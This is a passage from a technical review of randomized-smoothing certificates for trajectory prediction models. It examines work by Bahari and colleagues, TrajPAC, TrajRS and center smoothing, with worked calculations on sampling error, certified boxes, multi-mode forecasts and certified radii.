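If it doesn't, the effect on their published averages is probably small, because some boxes come out too narrow and others too wide. The effect on a single box is more serious, because a car that relies on it can't detect whether it is too narrow. Correcting every box would raise the average. If EqMotion's average FBD of 0.99 m comes from σ = 0.08 m and its forecasts are normally distributed, joint confidence of 95 per cent would increase that average to about 1.7 m with 100 copies, or 1.1 m with 1,000.

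The missing confidence level also weakens one of their objections to TrajPAC, the earlier verification method, which they describe as "probabilistic, and does not provide a guaranteed robustness". The same is true of every smoothing certificate computed from samples. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this for classifiers and distinguish their high-probability guarantees from the deterministic ones of a competing method.

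The two approaches still differ in whether their guarantees allow exceptions. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves, with confidence 1 − η, that its linear model of the predictor's error is accurate within a known margin on all but a fraction ε of the perturbed inputs. Here η bounds the probability of an unlucky sample, as α does in smoothing. Even with a good sample, the linear model may be off by more than the margin on that fraction ε, and an attacker would look for those inputs. A corrected smoothing certificate covers every perturbation up to R unless the sample was unlucky, and the developer can state the chance of an unlucky sample and make it as small as needed.

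In TrajPAC's defence, an attack found no counterexample in any case that the method had classed as robust, although a stronger attack might.

Bahari and colleagues also object to the number of samples that TrajPAC needs. Its theorem requires

K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

samples, where T is the number of observed positions and N the number of neighbours. For nine positions, no neighbours, ε = 1 per cent and η = 0.1 per cent, K is 5,182. Four neighbours raise it to 19,582. In smoothing, the number of inputs doesn't enter the calculation at all, which is a genuine advantage in crowded scenes. However, a comparison between TrajPAC's 30,000 samples and the 100 copies used by Bahari and colleagues is not like for like, because the 100 copies come without a stated confidence.

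### The forecast is also a sample

The certificate bounds the exact median, but a car computes its forecast as the median of a finite sample. If the sampled forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the median of 100 of them is typically about 0.06 m from the exact median. If a perturbation moves the exact median to the certified bound, the computed forecast will fall outside that bound about half the time.

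Cohen and colleagues faced the same problem with classifiers. Their prediction program returns a class only if that class clearly leads the vote, and otherwise abstains. With an error probability of 0.001, it abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images at 100 samples and on 1 per cent at 10,000. They warn that an attacker can make the program abstain often by choosing a perturbation, just inside the certified radius, that brings the vote close to even.

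A trajectory predictor cannot sensibly abstain whenever its median is a few centimetres off, but the bound can allow for this error. With 95 per cent probability, the median of 100 forecasts lies below the 58.7th percentile of the distribution they came from. By the percentile theorem, a perturbation of 0.1 m at σ = 0.08 m can move the 58.7th percentile no higher than the original 92.9th. Using the 92.9th percentile in place of the 89.4th therefore gives a bound that also holds for the computed forecast, with a separate error probability of 5 per cent. Estimating this higher percentile from 100 copies requires the 98th smallest forecast instead of the 95th.

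For all 48 bounds, the required percentile rises to about the 95th. Even the largest of 100 forecasts falls below that percentile in 0.6 per cent of draws, well above the 0.104 per cent failure rate allowed for each bound. Computing the bounds at this noise level therefore takes at least 135 forecasts.

### Sampling error in the mean

For the median, the program only needs to count forecasts on either side of a threshold, and the binomial distribution gives the error exactly. The mean also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes a similar distinction for classifiers, between a discrete case with a single chosen class and a continuous case with graded scores.

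When only the clamping range from l to u is known, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a sample mean. Rescale the clamped forecasts to lie between 0 and 1, and let Z be one of them and μ its exact mean. For any λ > 0, the chance that the mean of n forecasts exceeds μ by t or more is at most

(E[exp(λ(Z − μ))] · exp(−λt))ⁿ

This follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The logarithm of the expected value is zero at λ = 0 and starts with zero slope. Its second derivative is always the variance of some variable between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1/4, so the logarithm itself is at most λ²/8. Choosing λ = 4t reduces the whole expression to exp(−2nt²). The same limit holds for errors in the other direction. Setting it equal to α and converting back to metres gives the allowance

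t = (u − l) · √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

At 95 per cent confidence, with a range of −10 to 10 m and 100 copies, t is 2.45 m for one bound and 3.71 m when all 48 bounds have to hold together. The program has to add t to the sample mean before computing the upper bound and subtract it before computing the lower one. The table shows the result for a sample mean of 2 m, σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m.

| Mean used in the formula | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
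|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean of 2 m | −1.95 m | 5.49 m | 7.44 m |
| Sample mean, 95% for each bound | −4.22 m | 7.24 m | 11.46 m |
| Sample mean, 95% for all 48 bounds | −5.26 m | 8.03 m | 13.29 m |

The last interval covers two thirds of the clamping range, so it barely narrows down where the person will be. Reducing t to 0.1 m for a single bound would take about 60,000 copies. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the mean of 100 forecasts is typically off by only 5 centimetres, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the range. With mean smoothing, a wider clamping range therefore loosens the certified bound both through the theorem and through the sampling error.

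### Certifying with fewer samples

Recent work on reducing the number of samples mostly concerns classifiers. *RRISE* (2026) describes sampling for every input as too slow when an application needs a quick answer, and reviews three ways to reduce sampling. A program can stop sampling once its estimate of the radius is stable enough. It can use few samples on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones. It can also reuse information from a related classifier that it has already certified.

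The binomial formula assumes that n is fixed in advance. If a program instead checks its bounds after every batch and stops when they look good, each check adds a chance of error. Methods based on confidence sequences account for these repeated checks, and they could probably be adapted to the median, whose bounds also come from counts. Varying the number of samples seems promising for pedestrians too, since someone who walks steadily across an empty square probably requires fewer samples than someone who hesitates at a kerb.

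Developers can also save time by separating certification from everyday use. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues spent 110 seconds certifying each image with 100,000 samples, but only 0.15 seconds on a prediction with 100 samples. This separation works when a developer tests a trajectory predictor on recorded paths, but not when a car needs certified bounds while driving, because each new observed path needs its own bounds before the next position arrives.

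## From coordinate bounds to a region around the predicted path

Median smoothing gives a lower and an upper bound for each of the 24 output coordinates. Paired up again, these bounds form the 12 certified boxes, one for each predicted step. The position at step t occupies coordinates 2t − 1 and 2t, so its box is the set of points (x, y) with

LB₂ₜ₋₁ ≤ x ≤ UB₂ₜ₋₁ and LB₂ₜ ≤ y ≤ UB₂ₜ

If the bounds come from exact percentiles, all 12 boxes hold at once, because each of the 48 inequalities holds for every perturbation of length R or less. Only bounds estimated from samples need the stricter confidence level for the whole path.

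### Why later boxes are larger

For the predictor that repeats the last observed step, the boxes grow with each predicted step. Its x-coordinate at step t is (1 + t) · x₀ − t · x₋₁, so an error of total length R can move it by up to √((1 + t)² + t²) · R. For R = 0.1 m, this is 0.22 m at the first step, 0.92 m at the sixth and 1.77 m at the twelfth. The bound grows because an error in the last two positions is also an error in the person's speed, and the predictor multiplies that speed error by the number of steps.

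How fast the boxes grow depends on the predictor. For a predictor that fits a straight line through all nine positions and then extends it, the limits are only 0.07 m at the first step and 0.21 m at the last. Bahari and colleagues measured the growth for the smoothed EqMotion with σ = 0.2 m.

### Why the boxes overstate the danger

Each bound covers the worst perturbation for its own coordinate, but the worst perturbation usually differs between coordinates. In the predictor that repeats the last step, the forecast of x depends only on the observed x-values and the forecast of y only on the observed y-values. Moving the final x by 1.77 m uses all of the permitted 0.1 m error, leaving none for y. The final position can therefore reach any point of a disc with a radius of 1.77 m, but the certified box is the square around this disc. The square's corners are 2.50 m from the forecast, and reaching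 one would require an error of 0.14 m. The FBD is half the square's diagonal, so it overstates the largest possible shift by 41 per cent.

The boxes also don't restrict how far a path can move between one step and the next. For the same predictor, the limit at step 11 is 1.63 m. A path could lie 1.63 m to the left of the forecast at step 11 and 1.77 m to the right at step 12 without leaving the boxes, although the person would have to jump 3.4 m sideways in 0.4 seconds. No permitted perturbation produces such a forecast, because the predictor repeats the last observed displacement at every step, and a perturbation of 0.1 m can change that displacement by at most 0.14 m.

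For the mean, the corners of the box can be excluded. Averaging the forecasts' positions along any direction gives the mean forecast's position along that direction, so the variance certificate of Zhang and Frank applies to every direction, not only x and y. If the final positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 m in every direction and σ is 0.2 m, the smoothed forecast stays within a disc of radius 0.27 m, whereas the corners of the box are 0.38 m from the center. The median lacks this property because the median position along a diagonal generally differs from the position, along that diagonal, of the point defined by the medians of x and y.

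### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds a single distance between the original output and the perturbed one, rather than bounding each coordinate separately. Kumar and Goldstein developed the method for outputs such as images, where certifying every pixel separately accumulates uncertainty. For paths, the distance could be between the two final positions, the average over all steps or the largest at any step. The proof requires only that the distance be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

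The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs under noise. Call this centre c. The proof that it cannot move far has three steps:

1. Find a radius ρ such that the ball around c contains slightly more than a share Φ(R/σ) of the outputs. By the formula for the worst-case classifier, the ball still contains more than half of them after any perturbation of length R or less.
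2. Let c′ be the smoothed output after the perturbation. It is the centre of the smallest ball with at least half of the new outputs. The ball from step 1 also contains at least half, so the smallest ball has a radius of ρ or less.
3. One ball contains at least half of the new outputs and the other more than half, so at least one output lies in both. It is within ρ of c and within ρ of c′, and by the triangle inequality c′ is at most 2ρ from c.

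The ball's centre suits paths because it doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, and outliers don't affect it as long as they stay outside the ball. The exact centre is hard to find for many distance measures, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Applied to trajectories, this would return a complete path that the base predictor forecast, without mixing coordinates from different paths. The approximation raises the certified limit from 2ρ to 3ρ.

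However, the limit is loose when the perturbation is small. Suppose again that the final positions scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in x and in y, independently, and that σ is 0.2 m and R is 0.1 m. The ball must contain 69.1 per cent of the final positions, which gives ρ = 0.77 m. The certified limit is 1.53 m in theory and 2.30 m with the approximate centre, whereas the corners of the median's box are only 0.35 m from the forecast. Even for R = 0, when the smoothed forecast can't move, the formula gives 1.18 m, because the triangle inequality covers the case where the two balls barely touch.

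Center smoothing compares better when the output has many coordinates and R is large relative to σ. If all 24 coordinates of a path varied independently, 2ρ would fall below half the diagonal of the 24-dimensional box only once R/σ reached nearly 3. In Bahari and colleagues' experiments, R/σ is at most 1.25.

It also needs more samples. With Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings, the method needs at least 1,200 noisy copies to find a centre, at least another 1,200 to check that centre, and a third batch to measure ρ. If the check fails, the program abstains. They typically used 10,000 copies for the centre and a million for the certificate, and processing one example took one to three minutes on a GPU. In a test with a face detector and R/σ = 2, the typical certificate guaranteed that the box around a face would overlap the original box by at least 80 per cent.

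As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of center smoothing on trajectories, and Bahari and colleagues do not cite it. The most similar method is TrajRS, by Zhang and colleagues, which groups the forecasts for the noisy copies and returns the medoid of a group, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest. They chose a medoid because averaging can distort physically plausible paths. However, their certificate bounds the error relative to the true path, not how far the medoid can move.

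### Scoring a forecast together with its box

Certified-FDE, the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the final box, combines the accuracy of a forecast with the size of its box. If the true final position is (a, b) and the last position occupies coordinates 23 and 24,

Certified-FDE = √(max(|LB₂₃ − a|, |UB₂₃ − a|)² + max(|LB₂₄ − b|, |UB₂₄ − b|)²)

Suppose the forecast ends at (6.1, 0.0), and the final box runs from 5.2 to 6.8 m in x and from −0.5 to 0.7 m in y. The person ends up at (5.3, 0.8), which is 0.1 m outside the box in y.

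- The FDE is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13 m.
- The box measures 1.6 by 1.2 m, so the FBD is 1.00 m.
- The corner farthest from the forecast is (5.2, 0.7), at a distance of 1.14 m. This is more than the FBD because the forecast is not at the centre of the box.
- The corner farthest from the person is (6.8, −0.5), so the Certified-FDE is √(1.5² + 1.3²), or 1.98 m.

If the bounds are exact, no perturbation of up to 0.1 m can make the smoothed forecast miss by more than 1.98 m. The actual worst case may be smaller, because there may be no such perturbation that moves the forecast to the corner of the bounded region where the error would be 1.98 m.

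Bahari and colleagues also define a certified collision rate. The ordinary collision rate is the percentage of cases in which the predicted path collides with a neighbour's recorded path. The certified rate is the percentage in which at least one neighbour is inside the certified boxes. In the example, a neighbour who ends up at (5.4, −0.4) is 0.81 m from the forecast, which would normally be far enough to avoid a collision. But the neighbour is inside the box, so the case counts towards the certified rate.

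Despite its name, the certified collision rate isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit on the collision rate under perturbation. People have width, so a forecast at the edge of the box could collide with a neighbour standing 10 centimetres outside it. A predictor with very small boxes could even have a certified collision rate below its ordinary one. A high certified rate is also hard to interpret, because friends walking side by side are often inside each other's boxes without being in any danger.

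### Accuracy and robustness in the main experiment

The table adds the collision rates to the FDE and Certified-FDE that Bahari and colleagues reported for the four smoothed predictors.

| Predictor | FDE | Certified-FDE | Original collision rate | Smoothed collision rate | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 7.4% | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.4% | 9.0% | 49% |
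| AutoBot | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 8.8% | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.1% | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing itself changes the collision rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. The certified rate is about five to six times the ordinary rate. Bahari and colleagues interpret this gap, and the one between FDE and Certified-FDE, as evidence that the models lack robustness. But part of each gap comes from the certificate, because the boxes include corners that the forecast may never reach.

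Social-Force has the lowest certified collision rate even though it has the highest Certified-FDE. Its rules push pedestrians apart. Bahari and colleagues give this as the reason for its low ordinary collision rate, and it probably also keeps its boxes away from neighbours. The predictors rank differently on the two certified scores, so a developer would have to decide which score matters for the application.

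The most accurate neural network has the worst certified scores, and the least accurate has the best. But their Certified-FDE values differ by at most 7 cm, which is weak evidence of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, especially without margins of error. The order may also change when the predictors are compared at equal accuracy. At D-Pool's FDE of 1.23 m, interpolating between the published values for EqMotion gives an FBD of about 0.74 m. Adding the FDE gives a Certified-FDE of about 1.97 m, slightly better than D-Pool's 2.00 m, so EqMotion might be at least as robust as D-Pool at that accuracy.

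### The attack test

The gradient attack raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m. For the smoothed version, Bahari and colleagues computed a Certified-FDE of 1.87 m on the same part of the TrajNet++ data and for perturbations of the same size.

The 1.73 m and 1.87 m figures belong to different models, so they don't give a range for a single worst case. The original EqMotion's worst-case FDE is at least 1.73 m, and a stronger attack might produce an error of 2 or 3 m. The smoothed EqMotion's worst-case FDE is at most 1.87 m, apart from sampling error, and might be only slightly above its FDE on clean data. Smoothing may therefore have reduced the worst case by more than a metre, or increased it slightly, for instance from 1.75 m to 1.85 m.

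Bahari and colleagues cautiously describe their result as a worst case that is in the same range but guaranteed. They attacked the smoothed model in example scenes, and its forecasts stayed within the boxes, but they give no average error. An average error under attack would have set a lower limit on the smoothed model's worst case too, showing how much of the certified 1.87 m an attacker can reach. In the supplement, they announce two experiments with attacks but describe only this one.

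The attack results also give a rough idea of how much the corners add. The attack raised the FDE by 0.61 m, so it must have moved the forecast by at least that distance on average. EqMotion's average FBD in the main experiments was 0.99 m, and a square box of this size has sides 0.70 m from its centre. If smoothing changed the predictor's sensitivity only a little, the attack came close to the sides of the box, and much of the remaining distance lies in the corners.

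### Several possible futures

A predictor with k modes returns k complete paths, so Bahari and colleagues treat it as a function with k times as many outputs. For EqMotion with twenty modes, the program computes a median and bounds for each of the 480 coordinates, so each mode has its own 12 boxes. Bahari and colleagues then report all scores for the mode with the lowest Certified-FDE.

| EqMotion, smoothed | FDE | FBD | Certified-FDE |
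|---|---|---|---|
| One future | 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 2.07 m |
| Best of twenty futures | 0.39 m | 0.64 m | 1.38 m |

Bahari and colleagues attribute the smaller boxes to each mode concentrating on one behaviour. This is plausible, because a mode that always represents a left turn doesn't have to cover a right turn. But the scoring also contributes, because it uses the lowest of twenty Certified-FDEs, which tends to belong to a mode with a small box. The average size of all twenty boxes is therefore probably larger than 0.64 m suggests.

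A car cannot choose the mode this way, because the choice requires knowing the true final position. If it cannot rule out any of the futures, it has to account for all twenty boxes at each step, and together they may cover a much larger area than the single box from a predictor that outputs one future.

The three scores for twenty futures are also hard to reconcile. The distance from the person to the farthest point of a box is at most the distance to the box's centre plus half the diagonal. With a Certified-FDE of 1.38 m and an FBD of 0.64 m, the centre must be at least 0.74 m from the person on average. But the forecast's distance from the person, the FDE, is only 0.39 m, so the forecast must be at least 0.35 m from the centre of its own box on average. The scores for one future do not imply such an offset. Either the boxes for twenty futures are very lopsided around their forecasts, or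 the FDE comes from a different mode than the Certified-FDE. The March 2024 version reports the same FDE of 0.39 m, although it used a different rule for choosing the mode.

### When modes swap places

Certifying each mode separately works only if mode 1 means the same behaviour for every noisy copy. Suppose a predictor returns two futures, a left turn that ends 3 m to the left and a right turn that ends 3 m to the right. The left turn is mode 1 for 60 per cent of the noisy copies, and the right turn is mode 1 for the other 40 per cent. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the bounds are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles.

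The median of mode 1 is then the left turn, but its right-hand bound falls among the 40 per cent of copies in which mode 1 is the right turn, so the box stretches from 3 m on the left to 3 m on the right. The box of mode 2 covers the same 6 m. The model returned the same two paths for every copy, so the boxes are large only because the numbering of the modes varies between copies. The mean would do worse, since its two forecasts would end 0.6 m to either side of straight ahead.

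If only 25 per cent of the copies had swapped modes, both boxes would have stayed small. At σ = 0.08 m, fewer than 10.6 per cent would have to swap for the boxes to stay small. Swapping also produces lopsided boxes, with the forecast at one end, which might explain the poor fit between the scores for twenty futures. Bahari and colleagues assume that each mode captures a specific behaviour and don't report how often EqMotion's modes swap. For predictors that draw their futures at random, the numbering of the futures has no meaning.

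Chiang and colleagues had the same problem with object detectors, which list the objects in an image in no particular order. They divided the detected boxes into bins by location or object type, then sorted the boxes in each bin by position or by the detector's confidence. Binning keeps an extra object in one bin from shifting the numbering in the others. In an example with three objects, sorting alone aligned one of them between two noisy images, while binning followed by sorting aligned all three.

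The same idea should work for trajectories. Sorting the two futures in the example from left to right would make mode 1 the left turn and mode 2 the right turn, as long as the model predicts one of each. The certificate would remain valid, as it does with a denoiser. The program would have to sort whole paths by one property, such as their final direction, because sorting each coordinate separately would combine parts of different paths. If a noisy copy produces two left turns, however, mode 2 would also be a left turn.

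Clustered smoothing does not use the numbering. Figueiredo and colleagues pool the forecasts for all noisy copies, group similar ones and draw a box around most of each group, for example 85 per cent. They assign every possible output to the nearest box, then use fresh samples to estimate the share of forecasts that falls into each box and the region assigned to it. The usual shift by R/σ gives the lowest possible share after a perturbation. The smoothed predictor picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and returns its average. The certificate bounds the probability that this average lies inside one of the boxes.

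In 200 scenes from L-GAP, clustered smoothing stayed closer to the base predictor's range of forecasts than single averages did. Figueiredo and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the outputs of one distribution would have to move to match another. The distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for the plain mean and 5.18 for α-smoothing.

The certificate can become more conservative with every additional group, and it requires boxes that do not overlap, which is a problem for paths that run close together before they separate. The grouping must also stay the same for every perturbed version of the input, but the program derives it from the path it receives. A car that receives a perturbed path would form its groups from that path, and might therefore use a different smoothed predictor from the one the certificate covers.

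### Choosing the mode before smoothing

The March 2024 version by Bahari and colleagues handled modes differently. For each noisy copy, the program kept only the future closest to the true path, then took the median and bounds of the futures it kept. This gave an FBD of 0.51 m instead of 0.64 m.

This rule avoids swapped modes because the program selects a path by its position, not its number. However, it also pulls the results towards the true path, which makes the boxes look smaller. Suppose a predictor always returns a fan of futures whose end points lie 0.5 m apart along a line, and the person ends up somewhere on that line. The closest end point is then never more than 0.25 m from the person, so the end points selected for all noisy copies lie within 0.5 m of each other, however erratically the individual futures react to noise.

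The certificate is mathematically valid, but it applies to a function that no car can compute, because the function takes the true future path as an extra input. The 2025 version clearly improves on this, because the program computes all the boxes without the true path and uses it only to decide which box to report. Zhang and colleagues write that Bahari and colleagues certify only the single best mode. This describes the 2024 version, but the 2025 version certifies every mode and reports only the best.

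### Errors in everyone's path

In their main experiments, Bahari and colleagues kept the neighbours' paths fixed, and Schumann and colleagues smoothed and attacked only the target vehicle. A certificate computed this way assumes all neighbours' positions are exact. But a tracker makes errors for every agent it follows, and if the predictor reacts to neighbours, those errors affect the forecast too.

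The method extends to all the paths in a scene without any change to the proof. The program adds independent noise to every path, and the input grows from 18 numbers to 18 for each person. At a similar FDE of 1.13 m, the average FBD rose 22 per cent, from 0.99 to 1.21 m. Bahari and colleagues attribute this to the dependencies between people, which make the forecasts vary more when everyone's path is noisy.

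R is a stricter limit for the larger box because it applies to the length of the whole perturbation, which now combines the errors of everyone in the scene. For a person with four neighbours and R = 0.1 m, if all 45 observed positions are off by the same distance, each may be off by at most 10/√45 ≈ 1.5 centimetres, compared with 3.3 centimetres when the certificate covers one person. In a crowd of twenty, the limit falls to 0.75 centimetres.

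Allowing each of the five people a separate error of up to 0.1 m requires a total R √5 times as large, or 0.22 m. With σ = 0.2 m, this moves the bounds from the 31st and 69th percentiles to the 13th and 87th. For normally distributed forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the median could shift by up to 0.56 m instead of 0.25 m. Bahari and colleagues don't mention a separate R for this experiment, so their FBD of 1.21 m presumably applies to a total error of 0.1 m.

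TrajRS also adds noise to every path. In Zhang and colleagues' definitions of robustness, each person's path may change by up to the radius r, but their theorem limits the length of all the changes taken together as a single vector. A certified radius of 0.73 in a scene with five people therefore guarantees only 0.73/√5, or 0.33, per person if all five paths may be off by the same amount at once. With eight observed positions per person, that falls to 0.12 per position if every position may be off equally.

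Even when noise is added to every path, the certificate covers only errors in position. If the tracker misses a neighbour completely or reports one who isn't there, the number of inputs changes, and no value of R describes that error.

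## Fixing the tolerated error and certifying a radius

In TrajRS, by Zhang and colleagues, the user chooses a tolerated forecast error s and the program certifies a radius R for the input, which is the reverse of how the certified boxes work.

The calculation reuses the proof for classifiers. Call a forecast safe if it lies within s of the true path, and unsafe otherwise. This turns the predictor into a classifier with two classes, a case for which *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) states the radius. If a share p of the forecasts for the noisy copies is safe, with p above one half, safe forecasts remain the majority for every perturbation shorter than

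R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If the forecast final positions scatter around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in x and in y, and σ is 0.2 m, the radius grows with the tolerance as follows.

| Tolerated error s | Safe forecasts | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 39% | none |
| 0.75 m | 68% | 0.09 m |
| 1 m | 86% | 0.22 m |
| 1.5 m | 98.9% | 0.46 m |
| 2 m | 99.97% | 0.68 m |

At least half of the forecasts lie within s exactly when their median error is at most s. The formula is therefore the percentile bound for the median, applied to the forecast error (a single number) and solved for R. In the third row, no perturbation of up to 0.22 m can raise the median error above 1 m.

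Calculating the radius requires the true path, so developers can use the radius to compare predictors on recorded data, but a vehicle cannot use it to detect that its current forecast is fragile.

### Two definitions of a safe forecast

Zhang and colleagues define two ways for the output of a model that predicts several futures to count as safe. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires every future the model can produce to lie within s of the truth. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires this only of the future closest to the truth. They added the second definition because many models are designed to produce futures in different directions, and a tolerance that covers all of them would have to be very large.

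Many of these models also generate their predicted trajectories by random sampling. This doesn't invalidate the radius, because the classifier theorem, as restated in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), allows a random base function.

For the optimal prediction, the program works as follows:

1. It makes n noisy copies of the observed paths and draws k futures for each copy.
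2. It pools all the futures and sorts them into k groups with K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each group by its medoid.
3. It returns the medoid closest to the true path.
4. It counts the copies for which at least one future lies within s of the truth. From this count it computes a lower limit on p that is correct with probability 1 − α, using the binomial distribution.
5. If this limit is one half or less, or the returned path is itself unsafe, it declines to certify. Otherwise it puts the limit into the formula for R.

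To cover all possible predictions, the program draws 1,000 futures per copy and returns the medoid of the whole pool. "All" here means nearly all, because a copy counts as safe if a binomial limit again puts the safe share of its possible futures at 99 per cent or more. With α = 0.001, at most one of the 1,000 sampled futures may be unsafe.

### Results for the optimal prediction

Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors (Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MID and MemoNet) on the ETH/UCY pedestrian datasets, and two of the four on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records positions in pixels. They used 500 randomly selected samples, with n = 10,000, k = 20 and α = 0.001, and set the tolerated ADE to 2 m for ETH/UCY and 50 pixels for the Stanford Drone Dataset. The table gives the best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY in metres.

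| Noise level | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| σ = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

They conclude that smoothing causes no severe loss of accuracy. This fits the results for Trajectron++ and MID but not MemoNet, whose error nearly tripled. On the drone data, MID's error rose from 5.87 to 8.56 pixels with the weakest noise but fell to 5.94 with the strongest.

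The improvements probably come from the clustering, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The smoothed model's 20 forecasts are representatives chosen from 200,000 futures, so they cover the range of possibilities more evenly than the unsmoothed model's 20 random samples, and one of them is more likely to land near the true path. Clustering 200,000 futures for the clean path might help just as much, but the published comparison has no such baseline. Clustering alone, however, hardly explains the result for Trajectron++ at σ = 1.0, where the forecasts became slightly more accurate even though noise of 1 m adds an error of about 3.5 m/s to the apparent speed in each direction.

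A tolerance of 2 m is also large compared with errors of 0.2 to 0.6 m. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a car that wrongly predicts a pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian crosses slowly, at 0.75 m/s, a forecast that they will stand still has an ADE of 1.95 m, which is within the tolerance and so counts as safe.

The certified safety rate at radius r summarises robustness over many samples. It is the share of samples for which the program returns a safe path and certifies a radius of at least r. In the reported curves, the rate declines gradually as r grows, then drops sharply at the largest radius that n copies can certify, about 3.2σ for n = 10,000. More noise extended the curves to larger radii and slightly lowered the rate at small ones.

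They also attacked the unsmoothed models. Each successful attack proves that a model is unsafe at that radius, so the attacks give an upper limit on the unsmoothed safety rate. Certificates give a lower limit on the smoothed rate, and this stayed above the unsmoothed upper limit until the sharp drop. This is better evidence for smoothing than the attack test by Bahari and colleagues, whose two figures did not show which model had the better worst case, but it holds only if the certified rate describes the path that the smoothed predictor returns.

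### Results for all predictions

For the stricter definition, Zhang and colleagues report individual scenes, with 1,000 copies and 1,000 futures per copy. These are the certified radii for one pedestrian outside a hotel, with σ = 0.3:

| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
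| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

In a scene from the drone data, with σ = 3 pixels, MID's certified radius was 4.39 at a tolerance of 40 pixels, 6.60 at 50, and 7.29 at both 60 and 70.

The repeated value 0.73 is the sample-size ceiling discussed earlier, which is about 2.43σ for 1,000 copies. The value 7.29 is the same ceiling for σ = 3 pixels. Both values mean only that every copy was safe.

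Near the ceiling, small differences in radius can come from very few copies. With the same binomial limit, one unsafe copy in 1,000 lowers a radius of 0.73 to 0.70, AgentFormer's value at 5 m, and three lower a radius of 7.29 to 6.60. Larger gaps are more informative. AgentFormer's radius of 0.25 at 3 m corresponds to about 84 per cent safe copies, so it really did do less well than Trajectron++ and MID at this tolerance. But the comparison covers only one pedestrian, and a tolerance of 4 or 5 m excludes very little, because even a forecast of standing still has an ADE of 3.25 m for someone walking at 1.25 m/s.

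### What the radius implies for the returned path

The theorem guarantees that more than half of the forecasts remain safe after any perturbation of size up to R. However, the program returns a single path, the medoid, which can be unsafe even when most forecasts are safe.

Suppose s = 2 m and final positions are measured from the true one. If 17 per cent of the forecasts end at (0, 2), 17 per cent at (0, −2), 17 per cent at (−2, 0) and the other 49 per cent at (10, 0), then a majority of 51 per cent is safe. But the safe forecasts are far apart and the unsafe ones coincide, so the path ending at (10, 0) has the smallest average distance to the rest, 5.5 m compared with 6.2 m for the best safe path. The program would therefore return a forecast with an error of 10 m.

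A larger majority does limit the damage. If a share q of the pooled forecasts is safe, the triangle inequality shows that the medoid lies at most

s · (2q + 1)/(2q − 1)

from the truth. This is 3.5s when 90 per cent are safe and 5s when 75 per cent are, and it grows without limit as q approaches one half. In the hotel scene, about 90 per cent of the forecasts are certain to stay safe only up to a perturbation of 0.34 m, not 0.73 m. With s = 2 m, the returned path could then still be about 7 m off.

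The guarantee is weaker still for the optimal prediction. If half of the copies have one safe future among twenty, only 2.5 per cent of the pooled futures are safe, which is half the size of an average group. The safe futures may therefore not get their own medoid.

Step 5 checks the returned path only for the clean input, so the certified safety rate isn't a proven lower limit on how often the returned path stays safe under attack. The medoid is probably safe in most cases where nearly all forecasts are safe, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

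Choosing a different output would close much of the gap for a predictor that returns one path. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the forecasts. If more than half are safe, this ball has a radius of at most s and shares at least one forecast with the safe region, so its centre is within 2s of the truth. For a single coordinate, the median does better, because it lies in any interval that contains more than half of the values.

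### RS-Reg and a required probability

Two papers by overlapping teams work out radius certificates for regression models in general. In the first, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, consider a single run of the model on a noisy input. The user sets an accepted interval for each output coordinate and a probability P with which the output must fall inside it. If coordinate i does so with probability pᵢ on the clean input, the radius is

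R = min over i of σ · (Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(P))

Under the worst-case shift used throughout, a perturbation of length R lowers Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) by at most R/σ. The certified radius is the largest R for which the probability is still guaranteed to be at least P. With σ = 0.2 m and pᵢ = 0.95 for the weakest coordinate, the radius is 0.33 m for P = 0.5, the threshold used for a classifier, but only 0.07 m for P = 0.9. For P = 0.99 there is no certificate, because pᵢ is below 0.99 even without a perturbation.

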